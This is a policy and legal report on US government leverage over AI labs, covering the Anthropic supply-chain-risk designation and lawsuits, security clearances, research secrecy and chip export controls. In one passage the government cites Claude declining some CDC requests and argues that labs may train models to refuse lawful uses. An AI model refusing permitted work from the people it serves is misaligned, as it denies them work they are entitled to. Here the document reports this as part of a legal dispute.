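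Both sides also made their case in public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in democracies, and he discussed the subject with the *New York Times* on 12 February. Hegseth said the department would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars".

The two men met on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said that other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He said that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the DPA to compel it.

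Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

At 3:47 on Friday afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Department of War and others that relied on it. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. He said no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic, which he accused of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

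The department completed the paperwork afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on Monday 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received its letter on 4 March. That same day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract to say "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

### What OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the ban. The parts it published let the department use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. A few days later, after a public backlash, OpenAI added wording that ruled out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would supply the models only through the cloud, keep its safety systems running and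 involve engineers with security clearances.

These limits largely overlap with Anthropic's two. But Anthropic wanted flat prohibitions, while OpenAI's original terms mostly restated existing law and policy, which OpenAI said the contract fixed as they stood at signing. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater". His criticism has some merit when applied to the contract language, but if OpenAI does run its own safety systems on the department's network, it has a technical means of stopping some uses, which Anthropic never had.

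xAI had reportedly accepted the lawful-use standard for classified systems shortly before Hegseth's ultimatum. Google, whose Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, reportedly agreed to similar terms for classified work in April. According to press accounts, its contract describes mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without proper human oversight as unintended uses, but gives Google no right to veto a lawful operation.

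### The two laws behind the designation

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so on 9 March Anthropic went to two courts. Both laws let the department exclude a supplier, but they define the risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence provision from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
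| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a covered product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| What the secretary must find | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Warning to the company | The statute does not require one | Required first, except in urgent cases |
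| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

Section 3252 also requires the secretary to consult procurement officials and to tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. The department's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The law covers only supplies for national security systems, such as those for intelligence, military command and weapons. It doesn't allow a secretary to exclude a company from other agencies' contracts, or to stop a missile maker from using Claude to write its marketing material.

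### Whether an unreliable supplier is a security risk

The government has a serious argument about reliability, because a commander who plans an operation around software has to know that it will work. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued that a vendor makes operations less certain when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a product that missions depend on. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business.

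The department pointed to three incidents. In the first, Michael was alarmed when, by his account, Anthropic's leaders told him in a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its red lines. In the second, the commercial version of Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. In the third, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to one of the department's software vendors.

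Buying from another supplier might not fix the problem either, because other companies build Claude into the products they sell to the department, so it could reappear through a subcontractor. Michael put this more bluntly on CNBC on 20 November, saying that if the department's weapons suppliers can't use Anthropic's software to develop weapons, "they're a risk to our supply chain" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

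Lin found little evidence that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, the main danger in Michael's memo. Anthropic showed that it had no technical means to do so, and the government's lawyers dropped the claim. They argued instead that Anthropic might put something harmful in a future version. But the department tests every version before installing it, and the lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic had also worked with the government to resolve the CDC's problem, and Amodei had confirmed that the company had no objection to the military operation.

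Michael's remarks on CNBC don't fit the earlier record very well. He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, but neither side had disputed in Lin's court that the company was still refusing only two uses.

Part of the government's argument still holds. Nobody can fully inspect what a lab has trained into a model, and a lab with strong moral objections to certain uses has more reason than other labs to train its models to refuse them. That seems a sound reason for the department to choose another supplier. It is a weaker reason to ban the model from its contractors' work, and it gave the federal housing finance regulator no reason to stop using Claude, as the regulator did after Trump's order.

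### How two courts reached opposite results

Lin suspended the ban and the Section 3252 designation on 26 March and ruled against them on 27 August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that the statute is about covert acts such as sabotage, and that openly insisting on a contract term does not make a supplier an adversary. Lin also found that Hegseth had not genuinely considered milder measures, and that Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, had written the risk assessment instead of the intelligence under secretary. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

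She also concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. Michael had written in his memo that the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press, which supported the First Amendment conclusion. She noted, however, that the department could still choose any AI vendor it liked.

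The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May hearing Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box".

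Katsas and Rao formed the majority that upheld the designation on 25 September. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, they asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. They held that FASCSA does not require a supplier to have bad intentions, and that Claude's refusals at one agency and Anthropic's alleged objection to an operation were enough to make the concern reasonable. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA required the same kind of malice as Section 3252.

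Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the majority relied on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to supply updates. It therefore didn't matter to the majority that the company couldn't interfere with a model already on the department's network.

The courts disagree partly because of the difference between "an adversary" and "any person". Henderson's reading of FASCSA still seems more natural, because the definition starts with sabotage, and "otherwise manipulate" is an odd way to describe a usage policy the supplier has disclosed to its customer.

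The courts also disagreed about the government's motive, and the wording of the statutes can't explain that disagreement. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority thought Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had prompted the designation, and saw no connection to the company's public advocacy. The majority also treated the department's failure to give advance notice as a harmless error. Lin had found retaliation in the same events. Both accounts could be partly right. The refusal gave the department a reason to drop Anthropic, and the publicity may have made it want to go further.

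On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They called the process a sham in which the decision came first and the reasons later. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicts that the full court will probably take the case,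 because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. By late November the court had not announced a decision, and the two sides had not settled.

### How much the threat was worth

Anthropic's direct contract gave Hegseth very little leverage. It was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most about 0.7 percent of the company's annual revenue, which was running at about $14 billion in February 2026.

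Hegseth's order to contractors was much more dangerous. Anthropic rents a lot of its computing power from Amazon and Google, both of which have defence contracts. If they had obeyed the order literally, they would have had to stop supplying Anthropic, which could then hardly have remained a frontier lab.

Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a loss of $2 billion would have been ten times the maximum value of the contract. The estimates were the company's own, made in a lawsuit, but the government offered no evidence against them.

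The wider ban lasted about four weeks before Lin suspended it. In that time the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies cut off Claude or began to remove it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Trade associations told the court that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen.

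The narrower FASCSA designation has been in force since March. The department has asked contractors to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products, and has set itself a deadline of 30 September to end all Anthropic-related activity. Mondaq notes that contractors have to act only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing. But National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises defence contractors to treat the order as an active requirement, so some may drop Claude before they have to.

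The government itself found Claude hard to give up. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Claude in the war against Iran after the talks collapsed. In April, news reports indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, had begun to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model with advanced cybersecurity capabilities.

Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but no court has confirmed the figure, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian news report. Meanwhile, Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from $14 billion in February to almost $47 billion in May, and on 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing. It might have grown faster without the designation, and Lin gave little weight to financial results from after her injunction.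 Still, a lab in such demand can apparently survive losing defence work, though a smaller lab, or one that relied on military sales, might not. The part of the threat that could have destroyed Anthropic, the order to contractors, had no basis in law.

### Which decisions moved to the state

The government gained one partial control right over Anthropic, the power to stop defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. It had also asked for the right to decide what Claude may do, but did not get it because Anthropic kept its two restrictions. Anthropic also still decides what it trains, whom it hires and when it releases a model. To get this result, the department gave up Claude, at least for what Michael called "war activities", although its own secretary had praised the model.

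OpenAI, Google and xAI conceded more. The department now largely decides which lawful uses of their models are acceptable in defence work, subject to OpenAI's safety systems and the wording on surveillance and weapons, whose force is still uncertain. How much fear influenced the labs is unclear. xAI reportedly agreed before the ultimatum, and Altman said nobody had threatened OpenAI. But a lab that wanted to add a restriction now would have to consider what happened to Anthropic. The former officials argued that no company can promise safe development if any safeguard the department dislikes might lead to a designation.

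If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the department may also gain some influence over training. The majority accepted that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations, and counted this as part of the risk. A lab that wants defence business therefore has a reason to train out any refusal the department might object to. It can limit the effect by building a separate model for the government, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. Even so, the department could get retrained models without issuing the kind of order that would be hardest to defend under the DPA.

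## Security clearances and rules on staff and research

A lab that sells a model to the military normally chooses its own staff. But if the work involves classified information, the government decides which of the lab's people may do it and can limit what they say about it afterwards. The government classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret because its release could damage national security. Most of the rules are in Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Department of War, applies them to most companies.

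### Clearing the company

A facility clearance is government approval for a company to hold classified information. A lab can't apply for one itself. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, an agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor the lab for work that requires classified information.

1. The lab hands over its corporate records and names a senior manager, a security officer and an official who watches for insider threats. All three need personal clearances.
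2. DCSA looks at anyone else who owns most of the stock or can influence management. It can require these people to get clearances too, or let the board pass a resolution that shuts them out of classified information.
3. DCSA checks that the lab is an American company with a record of lawful conduct. It also has to judge whether foreign influence is tolerable and whether the lab poses an unacceptable risk to national security, which leaves it a lot of discretion.
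4. After approval, the lab has to inspect itself every year and admit government inspectors. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), they may arrive unannounced and examine any area the company controls.

If the lab later stops meeting the requirements, DCSA can invalidate its clearance, which bars the lab from winning new classified contracts, or revoke the clearance, which requires the lab to give up all its classified material. A lab can appeal a finding of foreign influence through the agency's own channels.

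A chief executive who serves as the senior manager must pass the government's checks, so DCSA has something close to a veto over who runs a cleared lab. The lab can weaken this veto by putting its classified work in a subsidiary with a different senior manager. DCSA assesses the parent and subsidiary separately, but it may decide the parent needs a clearance too.

### Clearing a person

The employer starts the process by deciding that someone needs access to classified information for a particular contract. It can't request clearances just to have cleared people in reserve. The employee fills in a long questionnaire about things such as foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. Investigators check records and may interview people who know the employee, and some agencies also require a polygraph.

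Officials then decide whether giving this person access is "clearly consistent" with national security. If they approve, the employee signs a secrecy agreement with the government and accepts continued monitoring. The employee still sees only what the job requires.

The employer can't overrule a refusal, and if officials suspend or revoke an employee's clearance, the employer has to cut off that person's access immediately. A contractor's employee can normally get written reasons and a hearing before an administrative judge. This procedure goes back to *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), in which the Supreme Court sided with an engineer at a private manufacturer. He had lost his job after the Navy revoked his clearance based on statements from people he couldn't question. But in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance, and since then judges have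 mostly let the executive branch decide who should have one. An employee can't appeal when officials withdraw a temporary clearance.

A president can also use clearances against a company. In April 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, who had run the federal cybersecurity agency during Trump's first term and had vouched for the security of the 2020 election. Trump also ordered the suspension of other clearances at Krebs's employer, the cybersecurity company SentinelOne. The company said this affected fewer than ten people and would not materially harm its business, but Krebs resigned a week later.

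### Foreign investors and proxy boards

Before it clears a company, DCSA has to deal with any foreign ownership, control or influence, which officials shorten to FOCI. A foreign stake of 5 percent can be enough to require a formal remedy, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. The remedies in DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* become stricter as the investor's power grows:

| Foreign investor's position | Usual remedy | What the investor keeps |
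|---|---|---|
| Some votes but no right to a board seat, for example 10 percent | Board resolution that shuts the investor out of classified information | Its votes |
| A board seat but no control, for example 25 percent | Security control agreement, with at least one cleared American outsider on the board | Its votes and its seat |
| Effective control | Special security agreement, with cleared American outsiders on the board | A minority of board seats and a voice in the business |
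| Effective control, where the company needs unrestricted access to secrets | Proxy agreement or voting trust | The profits, and a veto over a few major decisions |

Under a proxy agreement, three cleared American citizens cast the foreign owner's votes and sit on the board. The government approves them, and they must have no earlier connection with the company or the owner. The owner can only collect the profits and approve or block a merger, a sale of the business, a pledge of its stock, dissolution or bankruptcy.

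A proxy board is a well-established way to separate ownership from control. The government approves the proxy holders but doesn't get the votes, and the holders run the company as a business without taking orders from officials. The rule applies only to foreign owners, so the government can't use it to put a proxy board between a lab and its American founders.

OpenAI has taken money from Japan's SoftBank and Abu Dhabi's MGX, and Anthropic from Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. Because these are minority investors, the government would probably require one of the milder remedies. The Pentagon may soon receive more information about such investments. Armstrong Teasdale's *DoD's FOCI Expansion Proposal* (2026) describes a proposed rule that would require companies seeking defence contracts above $5 million to disclose their owners and any foreign influence. Squire Patton Boggs notes that this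 oversight has so far concentrated on classified work.

### How a lab divides its staff

American AI research depends heavily on people from abroad. MacroPolo, a think tank, estimated that 38 percent of top-tier AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. The National Foundation for American Policy found in 2023 that immigrants had founded or co-founded 28 of 43 leading American AI companies. Neither figure measures how many people the clearance rules would exclude, because many immigrants have become citizens and can apply for clearance.

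Suppose Northlight, the imaginary lab, employs 500 researchers and engineers, 300 of them US citizens. An intelligence agency wants a version of Northlight's model trained on intercepted messages, which are Top Secret. Northlight has a team of 50 that adapts models for customers, and the contract needs 25 people.

1. Twenty of the 50 are foreign nationals, so they can't take part. The government can grant a foreigner with rare and urgently needed skills limited access to some secrets, but never to Top Secret or intelligence information.
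2. Of the 30 citizens, eight don't want the government to look into their private lives. Officials refuse two of the rest. Northlight has 20 experienced people for the job and has to find five more.
3. The cleared team moves into a locked area with alarms and its own computers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safeguarding classified information*, Northlight has to control what people carry in and out. It copies its ordinary model into the area, but the version trained on the messages can't leave.
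4. A cleared researcher finds a training method that stops the model from losing track of long documents. It would improve the commercial model too, but it might reveal something about the messages, so she has to ask the agency. If the agency says the method is secret, Northlight can challenge the decision. It may have to wait 120 days without an answer before it can appeal to an interagency panel.

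The 200 foreign nationals keep their jobs, and Northlight still decides who builds its main model. But the people who know most about how the government uses the model can no longer talk freely to the people who train the next one. If the classified version misbehaves in a way that also affects the commercial version, the uncleared safety team may hear about it late or not at all.

The effect would be much greater if the government required a clearance for access to any frontier model. Forty percent of Northlight's technical staff would lose access before anyone failed an investigation. No general law requires this today, although export rules can restrict foreign employees' access to unclassified technology. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a report by The Information that administration officials considered barring foreign employees from frontier models, and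 that industry objections kept the idea out of Trump's June 2026 executive order.

### Secrecy over research

When a lab works under a classified contract, the agency tells it which details are secret, and its staff have to mark any document that draws on them. Research that the lab pays for itself is mostly outside this system. The government can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that is produced by or for it. Under the Code, a contractor's own research must also incorporate classified information the contractor had already received before it can be classified. A model that Northlight trains with its own money and without government secrets therefore can't become classified, however dangerous it is. This protection gets weaker as cleared staff carry ideas from one project to another, because a commercial model that uses a secret method could meet both conditions for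 classification.

**Pre-publication review.** People with access to the most sensitive intelligence sign agreements to submit writing that touches on it for government review before they publish. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without review, even though the government didn't claim that the book contained secrets. A researcher who signs a similar agreement and later writes a paper for a private lab may need the government's permission to publish it.

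**Secrecy orders on patents** apply directly to private research. Under 35 U.S.C. 181, if an agency head concludes that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent office must keep the application secret and withhold the patent (Federal Register, 2025). An order lasts a year, but the government can renew it.

The Federation of American Scientists (2018) counted 5,792 secrecy orders in force in September 2018. Most seemed to involve military technology. A speaker in the video *Your patent sucks* says there were only 18 "John Doe" orders, which cover private inventions in which the government has no stake, in the 2025 fiscal year. In 2013 the Federation of American Scientists thought that these orders might violate the First Amendment, but knew of no inventor who had challenged one in court on that ground. A frontier lab can easily avoid an order by keeping a training method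 as a trade secret, because the patent office then has no application to suppress.

The most far-reaching idea is that information can be **"born secret"**. Under the Atomic Energy Act, data on the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel counts as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, no matter who paid for the work, unless the government has declassified it. In 2001 the government classified a laser process for enriching uranium that an Australian company, Silex Systems, had developed.

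Lawyers dispute whether the First Amendment allows this. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after others published similar information, so no appeals court ruled on it.

There is no such law for AI, and the executive could not apply the nuclear one to ordinary AI research. Congress would have to write a new statute, and AI would be harder to define than bomb design, which is a narrow subject that few people outside governments study. Thousands of people around the world publish on how to train neural networks. A definition narrow enough to leave out most of computer science would probably miss the next important method.

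### What the labs have already done

Some labs have adopted parts of this system voluntarily. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had installed fingerprint scanners, developed sensitive models on isolated computers, and let staff discuss some projects only after the company had formally "read in" each person. Classified work uses similar measures, but OpenAI itself decided who got access. Wilkins suggested in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* that OpenAI might have been worried about Meta as well as China, since Meta was hiring away its researchers at the time.

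The measures don't seem to have been enough. In October 2026 the Justice Department charged an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that former employees weren't surprised. They said that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. Vetting might have kept one engineer out, but it would not have fixed this broad access, which OpenAI could restrict on its own.

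Defence against a foreign state is different, because a company may be unable to stop a determined state without government help. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites this finding from RAND, a think tank that does much of its work for the US government. In 2024 RAND researchers proposed five security levels for model weights. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 should stop criminal gangs and most insiders, and level 5 should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argued that Washington should treat the labs as strategic national assets, and warned that the necessary data centres and supply chains would take years to build.

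In June 2026 Trump told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to offer such help. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) lists threat intelligence, joint security exercises and help with personnel vetting, all for "willing" companies. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the Commerce Department's testing agreements with labs also allow tests in classified environments. Much of this help is useful only to a lab with cleared staff, so a lab that wants protection from China has a reason to seek clearances even if it doesn't want military customers.

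Former officials have also joined the labs. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. He understands what the agencies want, and they probably trust him. But he owes his duties to the company, and the government can't instruct or remove him.

Reserve officers are more literally state personnel. In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels, including Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Bob McGrew, its former research chief. They have to obey military orders on duty, and the government can call up reservists in an emergency. That gives the Army a claim on Weil's time, but no authority over OpenAI's products. An executive who advises the Army may also influence what it buys. Trump's June memorandum also called for an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of outside experts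 to help the government when needed, but did not mention any power to compel them.

### Whether cleared staff work for the state

The clearance system lets the government block people from seeing its secrets and, in a cleared lab, from holding a few senior posts. It doesn't let an official assign a researcher to a project, set her pay or stop her from resigning. The DPA doesn't either, since it excludes employment contracts. Cleared staff still work for the lab, but the government can end their access to part of their work.

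This veto matters more as more of the lab's work becomes classified. Today a lab could give up its clearance and would mainly lose some government business. If its best computers, its security and its most important models were all inside the classified system, a researcher who lost her clearance would have no useful job left at the lab, and officials would in effect decide who could work on frontier AI.

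Staff can resist by leaving or by protesting in public. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract expire. But the company reportedly accepted lawful-use terms for classified work in April 2026, so the protest won only a delay of several years.

AI workers can still organize. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that more than 1,000 AI company employees signed a July 2026 statement asking the government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development, and that researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, publicly warning that AI could kill everyone. These protests were about the danger of the technology, not state control. A government that wanted to direct a lab recklessly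 might face similar protests, and researchers can credibly threaten to leave because so many employers are competing for them.

Secrecy makes such protests harder. A cleared researcher who resigns is still bound by her secrecy agreement, so she may not be able to tell the public what alarmed her. She can report it to an inspector general or to Congress, but federal law may protect her only if she reveals a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to show when the risk is a catastrophe that has not yet happened. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a government-run AI project protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Its managers would have to resolve each complaint, and a researcher could stay anonymous by having a representative present hers. A private lab with a large classified division would need much the same arrangement.

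## Export controls on chips and models

A lab can avoid the clearance rules by turning down secret work, but export controls apply to any company that sends certain goods, software or know-how to foreigners. The main law is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which covers "dual-use" items, meaning items with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers it.

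Congress aimed the law at foreign buyers, but its duties fall mostly on the American companies that want to sell to them, because American officials have far more power over those companies than over a buyer in Shanghai.

1. BIS puts an item on its control list. Advanced AI chips are on it, and so are the servers that contain them.
2. The seller then needs a licence for some destinations. The same chip may go freely to one country and need permission for another.
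3. The company applies, and officials decide. They may start from a "presumption of denial", which some lawyers consider close to a ban, or judge each application case by case.
4. If they approve, they can attach conditions about the buyer, the quantity and the use.

The statute, as published on GovInfo, sets a nonbinding goal that decisions generally take no more than 30 days. The controls still apply after an item is first sold, so a foreign owner may need American permission to transfer a chip.

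Most of the power comes from the third and fourth steps. A company that exports regularly will soon need another licence, and presumably keeps that in mind when officials ask for something the rules don't require.

### Letters to one company

BIS can require a company to get a licence for a particular transaction by sending it a confidential "is informed" letter, without publishing a rule. The requirement applies immediately, with no public comment and no equivalent burden on competitors.

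According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before issuing a public rule. Nvidia and AMD, the two main American designers of AI chips, received such letters in 2025.

A company has few ways to challenge the decision. Most federal agencies must follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires public notice of new rules and lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions. U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts nearly everything BIS does under ECRA from both the notice requirement and this court review.

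Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that courts can still hear constitutional claims against BIS and stop it when it plainly violates a specific prohibition in the statute. Two earlier challenges to BIS failed because the plaintiffs couldn't point to such a prohibition. If BIS punished a lab for its public criticism, the lab could still bring a First Amendment claim like the one Anthropic won in California. The lab would have much more trouble arguing that officials had reasoned badly or ignored a milder option.

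### What Nvidia conceded to sell the H200

Until January 2026, BIS applied a presumption of denial to sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in China. Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow the sales in exchange for 25 percent of the revenue, and BIS published the new licensing policy on 15 January. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) lists the policy's main conditions.

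Suppose a Chinese internet company orders $100 million worth of H200s. The order is invented, but the conditions are real.

1. Nvidia has to show that the chip is below two technical limits, one on processing performance and one on memory bandwidth. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, gives these as 21,000 on BIS's performance scale and 6,500 gigabytes a second.
2. It certifies that the sale won't reduce the production capacity available to American customers. Its total shipments to China and Macau also can't exceed half of what it ships for use in the United States. If American customers have received 300,000 H200s, Chinese ones can receive 150,000.
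3. The buyer must have compliance procedures of its own, including screening.
4. Nvidia brings the chips from Taiwan, where they are made, to the United States, and an independent laboratory tests them.
5. At the border, customs collects a 25 percent tariff. This comes to $25 million if customs values the chips at their sale price.
6. BIS decides. Meeting every condition gets Nvidia a case-by-case review, with no guarantee of a licence.

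Nvidia accepted a cap on its sales in one market, based on its sales in another. It also agreed to route the chips through the United States and to lose up to a quarter of the price, unless its customers would pay more. The government gained some say over who uses the chips and who receives the profit, but none over what Nvidia designs.

Officials can also choose how fast they work. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve these sales faster.

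Nvidia still got fairly little business out of the licences. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible even though more buyers had approval. China's government was restricting imports to get companies to buy domestic chips. It let in the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company was understood to have an American allowance of up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

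Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of H200s and related licensed products for the quarter that ended on 25 October. If the tariff applied to all of it at full price, the government received about $600 million. On 17 November the company said it had stopped these shipments but didn't explain why. About 600,000 H200s were then in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland.

### Whether the government may charge for a licence

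Before the 25 percent charge, there was a cruder deal. In August 2025, days after Trump met Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the two chip companies agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from Chinese sales of two weaker chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. According to the *Financial Times*, cited in Reason's *U.S. Revenue Grab on Chip Exports Raises Legal, Economic Alarms* (2025), no American company had ever agreed to such terms for an export licence. Fortune (2025) described the deal as still theoretical that month, while the Commerce Department worked out the legal details.

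The two main legal objections to the 15 percent deal are that ECRA bans any fee in connection with an export licence application and that the Constitution bans taxes on exports. A former official told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the authority for the deal was "murky", even if it was a side deal outside the licensing process.

The administration called the later charge a tariff rather than a fee, and imposed it under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) sets out arguments on both sides. Defenders can say that customs collects the money on an import, that chips made in America would escape the tariff, and that judges have traditionally given presidents some leeway under this law. Critics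 can reply that the tariff exempts nearly all chips for domestic use. The chips bound for China probably wouldn't enter the United States if BIS didn't require them to be tested there.

The critics seem to have the better argument on the fee ban. Trump had said openly that he wanted Nvidia to "pay us as a country something", and the tariff seems to serve only to collect that payment. But no court has interpreted the ban, and a judge who cared mostly about the form of the charge might uphold it. The constitutional objection is stronger for the H200 than for the H20, because H20s went from Taiwan to China without passing through the United States.

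It isn't clear that a court will ever decide whether the bargain is lawful. Nvidia has little reason to sue, because if it won, the government could refuse the licences. Two of its shareholders went to court in Delaware in January 2026, but only to see company records. Dong thinks rival chip makers, cloud companies, AI labs and even some states could show enough harm to bring a case. Even so, a company that prefers an unlawful bargain to no bargain has little reason to challenge it, so the government can keep a power that Congress never gave it.

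Kalash cites revenue-sharing on chip exports and the government's stake in Intel as signs that AI is already being partly nationalized. Revenue-sharing gave the government income from Nvidia but no stock in the company, and that income could end as soon as the sales did.

### Chips for data centres abroad

A frontier lab usually doesn't sell chips, so these controls affect it mainly through the data centres it wants to use in other countries. The main example is the Persian Gulf, where OpenAI plans to use a one-gigawatt computing cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building in Abu Dhabi with American chips.

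In a May 2025 agreement with Washington, the United Arab Emirates promised to finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own, and to tighten its protections against the diversion of American technology. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. The detailed terms aren't public. OpenAI didn't have to hand over any control rights, but its expansion in Abu Dhabi depends on G42 keeping this permission.

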